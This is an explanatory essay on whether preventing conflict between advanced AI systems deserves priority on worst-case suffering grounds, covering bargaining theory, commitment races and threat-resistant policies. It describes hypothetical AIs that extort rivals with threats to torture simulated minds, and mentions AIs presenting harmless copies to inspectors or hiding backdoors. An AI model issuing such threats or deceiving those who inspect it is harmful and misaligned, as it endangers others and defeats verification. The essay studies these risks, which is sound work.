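# Skeptical objections to prioritizing AI conflict on worst-case grounds

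## The case for putting AI conflict first

Some researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence think that preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems should get resources ahead of other work on AI, even work on making these systems do what people want. Proponents of this view, the conflict priority, work mainly at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small research organisation. Their main argument is that, in the worst case, AI systems that fight or carry out threats against each other could cause more suffering than history has ever contained. A skeptic can agree that this would be terrible and still doubt that preventing it should come first.

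Proponents worry about standoffs that might go like this. Two AI systems, built by rival developers, are bargaining over the resources of the solar system. One wants as much computing hardware as possible and has no interest in anyone's welfare. The other acts for people who care deeply whether conscious beings suffer. The first system demands 60% of the resources and threatens that, if it gets less, a program it can no longer stop will run billions of simulated minds in agony. But the second system's designers had foreseen blackmail and built it so that it cannot give in. Neither side learns of the other's arrangement in time, and the program runs. Both would have done better with an even split, since the first system has used computing power on minds it cares nothing about and the second faces the outcome it most wanted to avoid.

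The published versions are less lurid. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both demands can be in place before either AI finds out about the other's. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) imagines something like the Cold War between AI systems, which could end in nuclear war or something worse.

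All of these end in costly conflict, an outcome worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached. The simplest model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In the version in Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 1. Both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each gains by convincing the other that he will not swerve, for instance by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. If both do this at the same moment, they will crash. Clifton treats carrying out a threat as similarly wasteful, even without a battle, because the threatener uses resources to do the harm and may face retaliation.

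The standoff over the solar system requires a multipolar world, one with several powerful AI systems, none of which dominates the rest. It could happen even if both systems were intent-aligned, meaning that each tried to do what its overseers wanted, as long as the hardware-builder's overseers wanted hardware.

The case for prioritising AI conflict also involves s-risks (the s stands for suffering), which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in history. Suffering on that scale would require a civilisation that has spread into space or that runs enormous numbers of digital minds, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all. People also differ on how bad an outcome must be to count as an s-risk. In *S-risks*, 80,000 Hours points out that a very large future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen simply because many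 more individuals would live in it, whereas people who talk about s-risks often mean futures worse than human extinction. The case for prioritising conflict is about futures worse than extinction.

### How the argument developed

Clifton developed the case in his agenda, which CLR published in January 2020. He worries that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the power of the bargainers, and that AI systems may bargain in ways people cannot, by binding themselves credibly, rewriting themselves or building successors, and modeling one another closely. To explain why rational parties might fight anyway, he drew on theories of war between states, including James Fearon's. The version of the agenda published under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name adds that failures of cooperation among powerful agents representing human values may be particularly harmful when they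 involve threats. The hardware-builder's threat is an example, since it works only because the other side cares about suffering.

Torges then described bargaining failure as an existential risk that is specific to worlds with several AIs and could end in extinction or worse. He compared it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which two governments came close to nuclear war even though both dreaded it. He urged AI developers to coordinate on the problem before their systems have to face it.

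The likelihood of such a war got much less attention than its mechanism. In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Clifton described several ways intelligent agents might end up fighting, including uncertainty about the other side's resolve, promises that neither side can make binding, incompatible commitments and a plain wish to do harm. He thought these made catastrophic conflict more likely than many people concerned with the long-term future appreciate, but he did not try to prove it. He assumed the chance was high enough to deserve concern, and in 2022 CLR researchers began from a similar assumption about the expected losses. That is a reasonable way to start a research programme, but it doesn't explain why the losses should be large.

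The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still works on conflict, but its focus has changed. Its *Research Overview* describes two agendas that cover most of its current work. One studies model personas, the characters that a language model can take on, especially malicious ones. The other studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave each agent at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. The usual example is a surrogate goal. Suppose the designers of the AI that cares about suffering had also made it care, slightly more, about whether anyone presses a certain harmless button. The hardware-builder would then have threatened to press the button, and when the bargaining failed, it would have pressed it and nobody would have suffered. CLR says the 2020 agenda still influences this work, but that its old list of priority areas is outdated.

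The field is tiny. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers on safe Pareto improvements. In its review of 2025, the center asked donors for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks of any kind.

### The chain of premises

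Laid out as an argument, the conflict priority has five steps:

1. Several powerful AI systems exist at the same time, and none dominates the rest.
2. Some of them fight, or carry out threats, although all of them would have preferred some settlement.
3. The fighting causes suffering on an astronomical scale.
4. Work done now makes that outcome less likely.
5. The expected gain from this work is larger than the expected gain from putting the same resources into alignment.

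"Expected" has its technical meaning here. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has the same expected value as saving a thousand lives for certain. So the expected gain from conflict work is roughly a product:

P(several AIs) × P(fighting, if there are several) × P(astronomical suffering, if they fight) × the share of that risk which the work removes × how bad the suffering would be

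The product of the three probabilities shrinks quickly as they fall. If each is one half, the chance of the bad outcome is one in eight; if each is one tenth, it is one in a thousand. This result means little until it is compared with the corresponding product for alignment work, which should include whatever alignment does to prevent conflict.

Very few people have put numbers into the chain. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* (2023), telofy, a user of the forum LessWrong, guessed that a multipolar takeoff, in which several AI systems become very powerful at around the same time, was about 90% likely, and that an s-risk was 1 to 10% as likely as that. Multiplying these gives 0.9 to 9%. telofy's own overall range was wider, 0.1 to 10%, for the period up to shortly after the arrival of superintelligence.

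These are one person's guesses, made without a model or data set, in a post that telofy called quick and dirty. The 90% is based on the observation that progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been slow enough for more than one developer to keep up. The 1 to 10% is based on the idea that a single coordination failure might start a war, and that one uncooperative AI with perhaps a hundredth of the others' power could ruin the outcome for everyone.

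The second guess combines the chance that AI systems fight with the chance that the fighting causes astronomical suffering. If all of the s-risk comes from conflict, which is close to telofy's view, and AI systems in a multipolar world have an even chance of fighting, then between 2 and 20% of the fights would have to end in astronomical suffering for the guess to be correct. If they fight only one time in ten, the range is 10 to 100%. Someone who expects AIs to be good at settling therefore has to either believe that the rare fights would be much more likely to end in astronomical suffering or give up the estimate.

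### Why the worst case carries the weight

Conflict between AIs would be bad even if it caused no astronomical suffering. CLR's 2021 post notes that it could kill everyone, make other existential risks worse, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. But on these grounds it is one of many serious risks, including pandemics, ordinary nuclear war and misaligned AI, and there is no obvious reason to put it first.

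Suppose, for illustration, that misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, that war between AIs has a 2% chance of doing so, and that a given sum of money would cut either risk by one part in a thousand. The money would lower the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points if spent on alignment, but by only 0.002 if spent on preventing conflict. Preventing conflict would be the better use of the money only if the money were more than ten times as effective there, or if the outcome it prevented were more than ten times as bad as extinction.

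Proponents argue that money spent on preventing AI conflict goes further. telofy estimated that the field of s-risks from AI had about a tenth as many people as alignment, so a newcomer might find easier problems in it. He compared the task to a shooting range, where it is much easier to avoid killing the people next to you than to hit the centre of the target. In 2021, Clifton argued more cautiously that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else right. But he added that general work on alignment and cooperation might turn out to be the best way to reduce conflict too, and that keeping an AI out of conflict after alignment has failed might be harder than stopping alignment from failing. It is unclear whether these arguments add up to a factor of ten.

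The badness of the outcome, by contrast, has no natural ceiling. In an imagined personal trade, telofy would accept one second of extreme suffering in return for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million. telofy admitted that the ratio varies wildly between imagined scenarios. Still, a factor of ten in probability hardly matters to anyone who has a remotely similar ratio and thinks a war between AIs could produce suffering on the scale of a galaxy.

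DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda depends on the stakes in this way. He concedes that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but he argues for working on them now because this is not certain enough, given how much harm a failure could do. If the stakes were ordinary, few people would devote a career to making a likely outcome somewhat more likely.

This makes the case for prioritizing conflict unusually sensitive to moral views. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni lists three premises behind the wider concern with s-risks: that we should try to influence the long-term future, that reducing intense suffering is among the most important ways to do so, and that avoiding the worst plausible outcomes is the most effective way to reduce it. He also grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Classical utilitarianism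 weighs happiness as heavily as suffering, so on that view a flourishing future may be worth so much that preventing extinction comes first. 80,000 Hours concentrates on extinction partly because it guesses that futures worse than extinction are very unlikely. Clifton thought it safe to say that work on conflict is more clearly important to people who prioritize reducing suffering than to others who care about the long-term future.

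A reader who puts suffering first must still decide whether to focus on conflict, since it is only one route to an s-risk. DiGiovanni's guide also covers minds that suffer as a by-product of useful computation, dictators who enjoy cruelty, wild animals spread to other planets, and training errors that turn an AI meant to reduce suffering into one that increases it. CLR concentrates on conflict because conflict and the motives that feed it seem to be among the most plausible causes of suffering on this scale.

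The objections apply to different steps of the argument. Skeptics who doubt that the AIs would fight argue that capable agents would settle, that a sound bargaining policy would make threats pointless, and that there is little evidence on how advanced AIs bargain. Another objection is that even if the AIs fought, this would not often lead to astronomical suffering. A further objection is that aligned or more capable AIs could solve the problem themselves, which would make working on it now less valuable. Skeptics also challenge the final comparison with alignment, arguing that the estimates are speculative and that the argument is Pascalian (it lets a tiny chance of an enormous harm outweigh everything else).

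## Whether rational agents would settle instead of fighting

War destroys things that both sides would have liked to keep. Two agents who agree on how a war between them would probably go can instead divide the prize as the fighting would have divided it on average, and keep what the war would have destroyed. If that is right, the two AIs in the standoff over the solar system should never carry out a threat, and AI systems will rarely fight when all of them would have preferred some settlement. Greater intelligence seems only to strengthen the objection, because a superintelligence is unlikely to overlook the wastefulness of war, which political scientists noticed long ago.

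### The range of deals that beat a war

People who write about AI conflict still start from a small model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the fighting costs them c_A and c_B. On average, a war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A would rather take any share above p − c_A than fight, and B would rather settle as long as A's share is below p + c_B. The shares between those limits form the bargaining range, which has width c_A + c_B, so as long as fighting costs something, there are deals that both sides prefer to it.

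Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If each side would lose 0.3 instead, both would prefer any split that gives A between 0.3 and 0.9. A more destructive war therefore leaves more room for a deal. This is awkward for proponents, because the wars they worry about most are extremely destructive, and A and B have the most reason to avoid such wars, provided the destruction falls on things A and B care about.

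Fearon needed three assumptions, none of which he thought especially strong. The first is that both sides know there is one true probability of A winning, even if they estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would accept half the prize instead of a coin flip for all of it. The third is that they can divide the prize. Fearon was skeptical of claims that a prize is indivisible, because the parties can usually pay each other off, bring in other issues or draw lots. He noted that Mafia dons apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Computing hardware and energy look much easier to divide than the Spanish throne, the prize that set off the Franco-Prussian War.

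Disagreement about who would win is a more serious problem. In another of Fearon's examples, two people are dividing $100 and can fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If both put their chances at 50%, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. But at least one of them is wrong. Fearon followed the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. So if they disagree, one of them must know something that the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it.

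### What AIs could do that governments can't

Governments are bad at sharing this kind of information and at binding themselves to agreements, but AIs might be much better at both. Clifton describes how AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs with roughly the full range of human abilities) could do this in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, even though he supports prioritizing AI conflict. An AGI could copy itself and let its counterpart examine the copy to learn what commitments the original had made. Two AGIs that agreed on a treaty could also build a successor whose goal was to act on it, which he calls a value handshake.

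Enforcing a settlement might also be easy, even without a court or police force. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program to play on its behalf, and let the programs read each other's source code. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect.

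In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind and helped to found the Cooperative AI Foundation, discussed this sort of optimism as the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", which holds that very advanced AIs would be extraordinarily good at cooperating with one another. He credited the most compelling version to the researcher Carl Shulman. In it, two AIs jointly build a third from scratch, each checking that it doesn't secretly favour the other, and then hand over power to it. Dafoe also cited the game theorist Robert Powell, who argued that every cooperation problem is a commitment problem, since the parties could resolve any dispute if they could commit to obeying a judge. If Powell is right, a trustworthy jointly built AI would remove most causes of war at once. Dafoe himself thinks we shouldn't count on super-cooperative AGI, though AI might go much further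 towards solving commitment problems than we realise.

### How rational agents end up fighting anyway

Fearon gave two explanations he found convincing for why two rational sides might go to war instead of reaching a deal inside the bargaining range. They may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to the deal. Clifton adds miscoordination, in which peaceful outcomes are available but the agents fail to arrive at the same one. He argues informally that these three causes cover every case in which agents who maximise expected value end up in costly conflict, apart from a few edge cases that he finds implausible. Spiteful agents need separate treatment, because they may not consider fighting costly.

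The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add the costs of peace as a reason to fight, since an armed truce can be so expensive to maintain that one war looks cheaper. This is arguably a commitment problem too, since two sides that could bind themselves to disarm would not have to pay for the truce.

Private information is the easiest cause to work through with numbers. In this example, the cost of war is still 0.1 for each side, but only B knows how strong B is. There is an 80% chance that B is weak, in which case A would win a war with probability 0.8. There is a 20% chance that B is strong, in which case A would win with probability 0.4. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

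A weak B can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so it will accept 0.1. A strong B can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and will fight if it gets any less. Offers between 0.1 and 0.5 are pointless, because they give more to a weak B without satisfying a strong one. That leaves A with two sensible options:

| A offers B | If B is weak (80%) | If B is strong (20%) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Deal, A gets 0.9 | War, A gets 0.3 | 0.78 |
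| 0.5 | Deal, A gets 0.5 | Deal, A gets 0.5 | 0.50 |

A makes the low offer, and one time in five there is a war.

Neither agent miscalculated here. The low offer was clearly better ex ante, meaning given what A knew when it chose. Ex post, meaning given what happened, a war against a strong B leaves A with 0.3 and B with 0.5, when both would have done better with 0.4 and 0.6. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks many people who dismiss AI conflict confuse these two standards. Conflict is wasteful ex post by definition, but it doesn't follow that an agent's best strategy, given what it doesn't know, will always avoid conflict.

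A learns nothing if a strong B simply says that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to raise its share from 0.1 to 0.5. Fearon proved a general version of this for a game much like the one above. If announcements don't themselves affect either side's payoffs, and A doesn't pick its demands at random, then talking changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. He found the same pattern in July 1914. Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was certain to be "some blustering" from St. Petersburg. Actions such as mobilising troops are more convincing, because a state that isn't prepared to fight will hesitate to take them, but they are convincing partly because they make war more likely.

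A would still gamble if the numbers were very different. By cutting its offer from 0.5 to 0.1, A gains 0.4 if B is weak and loses 0.2 if B is strong, so the low offer is better for A unless the chance that B is strong is above two in three. A would also keep gambling if war were much worse for it. If B's cost stayed at 0.1 and A's rose, A would make the low offer until a war would cost it one and a half times the entire prize. An agent that expected a war to ruin everything it valued would therefore make the higher offer, but the hardware-builder has much less reason to, because it cares nothing for the minds that would suffer.

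### When nobody can promise peace

Even if A and B knew everything about each other, they might be unable to hold each other to a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers a quiet life to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other to leave him alone.

The same thing can happen in the bargaining model when it pays to strike first. In the earlier example, A wins an ordinary war with probability 0.6. If attacking first raises this to 0.75 and being caught by surprise lowers it to 0.45, A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is at most 0.55. Both sides would still prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to an ordinary war, but under every such split at least one side does better by attacking first. Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused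 many wars. He thought the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of workable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

He took shifts in power more seriously. A state that is getting stronger can't credibly promise not to use that strength to demand more later. Its rival may attack now to avoid the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept in ten years, even if it doesn't fear invasion.

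Shifts like this could be a bigger problem for AIs than for states. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about war between AIs and people, but some of its argument also applies to two AIs. AI abilities can improve in sudden jumps, and AIs that improve AIs could speed this up. Goldstein notes that rational rivals have time to adjust their bargain when power shifts gradually, but may not when it shifts suddenly. He also points out that a dispute over whether an AI may improve itself is hard to settle by compromise, because letting it improve even a little already shifts power.

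Goldstein's points about information apply less clearly to conflict between two AIs. AI abilities are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and there is no record of how AIs fare in war, all of which would make it harder for two AIs to agree on who would win. But they might be far better at judging each other than people are at judging either of them, especially if their training was similar. Goldstein's worry that people will be overconfident has no obvious counterpart between AIs. He also worries that AIs and humans would lack focal points, the conspicuous stopping places, such as a coastline or a taboo on nuclear weapons, that help enemies keep a war limited. Two AIs might lack them too. But if they only had to coordinate on a restraint both wanted, talking should usually be enough, and Fearon found it farfetched that two states would fail at this.

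### Whether openness would remove the causes

In the example with the unknown B, a strong B could prevent the war by proving its strength. A would then offer it 0.5 and they would settle, which raises A's average from 0.78 to 0.82. Because A avoids the losses of fighting, it could offer a little more to reward B for the proof. A weak B would have no proof to show, so A would infer its weakness from its silence. Economists use the term "unraveling" for this process, in which the option to provide proof can be enough to reveal all the private information.

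Sometimes giving the proof is dangerous. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. According to Fearon, the Japanese couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, partly because the Russians wouldn't have believed them and partly because explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

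*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models a similar difficulty. One country doesn't know whether its neighbour's army is strong or weak. The neighbour could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. So a strong neighbour keeps the inspectors out, and war breaks out if the first country thinks the neighbour is unlikely enough to be strong.

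Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. The neighbour admits the inspectors only if the other country has already made a binding commitment to settle and not to exploit the weak point. In the general version, each agent chooses a device that examines everyone else's devices. If all the devices match, they reveal their owners' private information to one another and carry out an agreed plan. If one agent has chosen a different device, the others punish that agent without revealing their private information to it.

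DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that with such devices, agents can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as it would be if the others set out to punish it. "Sustain" means that no agent gains by switching to another device on its own. Some of these outcomes involve no waste, so private information no longer makes war unavoidable. This may be the best theorem on the skeptics' side, although it comes from two researchers at CLR.

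However, the theorem assumes that the agents can prove what they know and can't fake the proof, and that they can bind themselves to rules that depend on one another's rules. It also assumes that they start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and that they share a source of randomness they all trust. Even then, the theorem shows only that peaceful arrangements exist, and the agents still have to pick the same one. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their model an idealised standard and note that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment ability it requires.

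They also give a version for ordinary programs, which don't need to be identical to cooperate. Each program simulates the others and cooperates if they do. To keep the programs from simulating each other forever, each one cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, which an opponent can exploit slightly.

None of this helps if an AI can present a harmless copy for inspection while something else makes its decisions. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem, along with the danger that letting someone read an AI's code will leak its secrets. To prevent leaks, they suggest putting copies of the AIs in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other's code but report only what the agents have agreed to reveal. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to smuggle anything out, but both sides would have to trust the box.

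Dafoe raised a worse possibility, that an AI could hide a backdoor in its own architecture that reverses the meaning of everything an inspector reads. The backdoor could be so subtle that the inspector would be very unlikely to find it. Even an honest copy might become inaccurate later. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, lists code that changes after inspection among the problems for this whole approach.

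A jointly built successor avoids some of these problems, since both sides can watch it being built from the start and neither has to open itself to inspection. They would still have to trust the hardware it ran on, and each would have to be sure that the other had handed over all its power. The optimistic argument requires detection to get ahead of deception as AIs become more capable, and nobody knows whether it would.

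### The order in which abilities arrive

Even if fully mature AIs could verify almost anything about each other, they would first have to get through a period when they couldn't. Clifton thinks that the early part of a multipolar takeoff is the most plausible time for things to go wrong. If designing a more transparent successor takes a long time, an AI that stops to do so may fall behind a rival that doesn't. AIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or understand an opponent's workings. In that case, early AGIs might not be much better than people at preventing war.

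Even if perfect openness would end most conflicts, partial progress toward it could make things worse. Clifton warns that an actor whose commitments have become more credible may make more threats, some of which will fail and have to be carried out. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Kovarik and colleagues found that being able to simulate an opponent can help agents cooperate when distrust is the only barrier, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

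Clifton also suggests that some obstacles may never go away. In the far future, an AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on too many things to summarise, and the only way to find out would be to run simulations that take a lot of computing power.

This seems a weaker reason to expect war, because the two sides don't need perfect knowledge. Suppose inspection had narrowed A's uncertainty so much that a strong B would hold out for only 0.02 more than a weak one. A would now gain 0.02 from the low offer if B was weak and still lose 0.2 if B was strong. The low offer would be worth making only if the chance of a strong B was below 1 in 11. In this model, better information sharply lowers the highest risk of war that A would accept, and a more destructive war lowers it further, though neither brings it to zero.

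Miscoordination is harder to fix with openness. In the original example, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting, but A wants 0.7 and B wants A to get 0.5. If A commits to demanding 0.65 before learning that B has committed to demanding 0.45, their demands add up to 1.1 and they fight, even if each knew the other's strength exactly and both commitments were perfectly credible. DiGiovanni argues that splitting the prize according to each side's chance of winning, which he calls a "mock fight" deal, is only one of many deals that beat war, and each side has a reason to hold out for a better one. Clifton thinks conditional commitments could help, such as an agreement to try a second round of bargaining if the first demands are incompatible. People also disagree about whether agents would rush into such commitments and whether a policy of fair demands would stop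 them.

### How confident to be

DiGiovanni agrees with the skeptics that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because they are riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept. But he thinks the usual arguments for peace don't justify the confidence people place in them, because many kinds of minds are possible, and some might decide that exploiting others was worth the risk of a fight.

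Proponents haven't shown how often rational agents would fight. Fearon accepted a similar criticism of his own theory. States always have secrets and always lack a world government to enforce their deals, so these facts alone can't explain why some disputes end in war and others don't. The 20% risk of war in the worked example simply follows from the assumption that a fifth of opponents are strong.

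A skeptic therefore has good reason to think any particular dispute between capable AIs will end in a settlement. But there could be many disputes, and the risk of war accumulates across them. If AIs settled 99% of their serious disputes, and each outcome was independent of the others, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one war in fifty disputes. The chance would be much lower if the AIs soon merged into a joint successor and had no further disputes. Most of the danger would then come from the few disputes before the merger, when the AIs had the least practice at verifying their rivals' claims.

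## Whether a sound bargaining policy makes threats pointless

Two AIs that lock in incompatible demands can end up at war even if each knows the other's strength exactly. This looks like an avoidable mistake, since either could have waited to see what the other wanted. Proponents answer that an AI that waits gets a worse deal than one that commits first. Skeptics think committing first helps only if the other AI gives in, and they propose a policy for responding to unfair demands that is meant to remove the incentive to make them.

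### Why agents might race to commit

The worry got its name from Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing to its demand before learning the other's. Kokotajlo thinks agents can get into such races if they choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them, even if the threatener engineered the situation. When two of them meet, the one that has already committed can dictate terms to the one that hasn't.

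An AI that works out what its rival will demand before choosing its own demand has in effect moved second, even if the rival hasn't been switched on yet. So each AI has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little about the other and perhaps little about bargaining.

Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both rules are respectable. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of hardware and B has no use for more than 50. Nash gives them 50 each. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A about 67 and B about 33, so that each gets two thirds of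 what it could use. If A has committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, each will treat the other's demand as bullying when they meet years later, and they will fight.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo doubts that this tells us much about AIs. An AI might bind itself permanently by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

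He wouldn't have been surprised if solving bargaining turned out to be even more important than aligning AI with human values, though he didn't claim that disastrous commitments were the likely outcome. He wrote that if an aligned AI ended up fighting other value systems all over the universe, we would wish we had built one that only wanted paperclips.

### The fair-demand policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. He illustrated this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

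An agent that accepts anything better than nothing will get offers of $1. It could reject everything below $5, which removes any reason to make a low offer, but then it gets nothing whenever someone makes one anyway. Yudkowsky's policy is to demand a fair share and accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer would expect to earn more by offering a fair split. If the fair share is $5 and the proposer tries to keep $6, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. If the proposer tries to keep $9, the probability is just under 5/9.

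| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The proposer earns no more from a low offer than from a fair one, even by committing to the low offer in advance. The responder's answer depends on how much the proposer is trying to keep, regardless of when or how the proposer chose that amount.

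This also makes honest disagreements about fairness less dangerous. In the hardware example, B thinks A should get 50 and A demands 67. If refusal would leave both with nothing, B would accept just under 75% of the time. A one-in-four chance of a breakdown is still bad, but war was certain in Kokotajlo's version. If A had asked for only 52, B would have accepted about 96% of the time.

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. On this view, a responder deciding whether to take $1 also determines what the proposer predicted when making the offer. If the proposer offered so little because it predicted that the responder would accept, accepting is a mistake. Yudkowsky developed an early version of the theory because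 he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks we should be just as suspicious of the idea that rational agents must race to commit.

### How often the target must refuse

In 2024, Mikhail Samin applied the policy to threats in general. In his version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average of 2, which Samin treats as the fair outcome. If the other driver commits to going straight, Samin recommends swerving about 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages slightly less than 2, so he would have done better to agree to the coin toss.

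A 3% chance of a crash is enough here because a crash is so bad for the driver making the threat. Samin doesn't work out what happens when a threat is cheap to carry out, but it follows from his rule. Let c be what carrying out the threat costs the threatener, and r the probability that the target refuses. The threatener gets 5 if the target gives in and loses c if it refuses, so threatening doesn't pay as long as

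5(1 − r) − cr ≤ 2, which means r ≥ 3/(5 + c).

| Cost to the threatener of carrying out the threat | Lowest refusal rate that removes the profit |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 60% |

The formula doesn't include the harm to the target. If carrying out a threat harms the threatener by 1 and the target by a million, the target must still refuse half the time. If someone makes the threat anyway, the target's expected loss from refusals alone is 500,000.

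In the standoff over the solar system, the hardware-builder would lose some computing power by running its program, but that loss is small compared with a tenth of the solar system. The other AI would have to refuse very often to make the threat unprofitable, and each refusal would leave billions of minds in agony.

Whether such a policy is worthwhile depends on how many threats it prevents. Suppose the threatened harm is 1,000 times as bad for the target as giving in, and the target must refuse half the time. The target then loses about 500 times as much per threat as an agent that always gives in, so the policy is worthwhile only if it cuts the number of threats by a factor of more than 500. If a refusal rate of 3% is enough, the required factor falls to about 30.

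This comparison makes giving in look better than it is, because demands on an agent that always gives in would keep growing. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he becomes someone who always carries out his threats. He can then make the other his slave, and the only limit on his demands is that the slave's life must stay worth living. If giving in is a tenth as bad as the threatened harm, a policy of refusing half the time needs to prevent only about four threats in five to do as well as always giving in.

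In Parfit's example, a slave escapes by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. But one day the master forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The slave refuses, and they die. Parfit thought it had been rational for the slave to change his disposition but irrational to refuse at that moment, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. A supporter of logical decision theory would say that refusing was right, because the policy that freed him required it. Both men would still be dead, though, and if the threatener had been more patient and the threat had done him little harm to carry out, the victim might have been the only one to suffer.

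### Threateners who don't look first

Samin's arithmetic applies to a threatener who knows how the target will respond. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that reliably preventing conflict also requires either that nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the policy, or that the agents that don't adopt it choose their own policies in response to it. He finds neither condition plausible enough to rely on.

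Capable agents usually converge on the best way of solving a problem, but they may not converge on a way of bargaining, because which way works best depends on who else is bargaining. An AI that had met mostly pushovers in its early, minor disputes would learn something quite different from one that had met mostly stubborn opponents. DiGiovanni adds that two AIs could accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still start from different beliefs, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. One AI's choice of the fair-demand policy would then be weak evidence that the other had chosen it.

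The alternative is for the threatener to look at the target's policy and adjust, but DiGiovanni asks why it would. The target refuses to be swayed by the threatener's commitment because an agent that can be swayed gets exploited. The threatener can reason the same way, so each side wants the other to adjust. If many targets give in to irrevocable demands, the threatener should make one without basing it on any particular target's policy.

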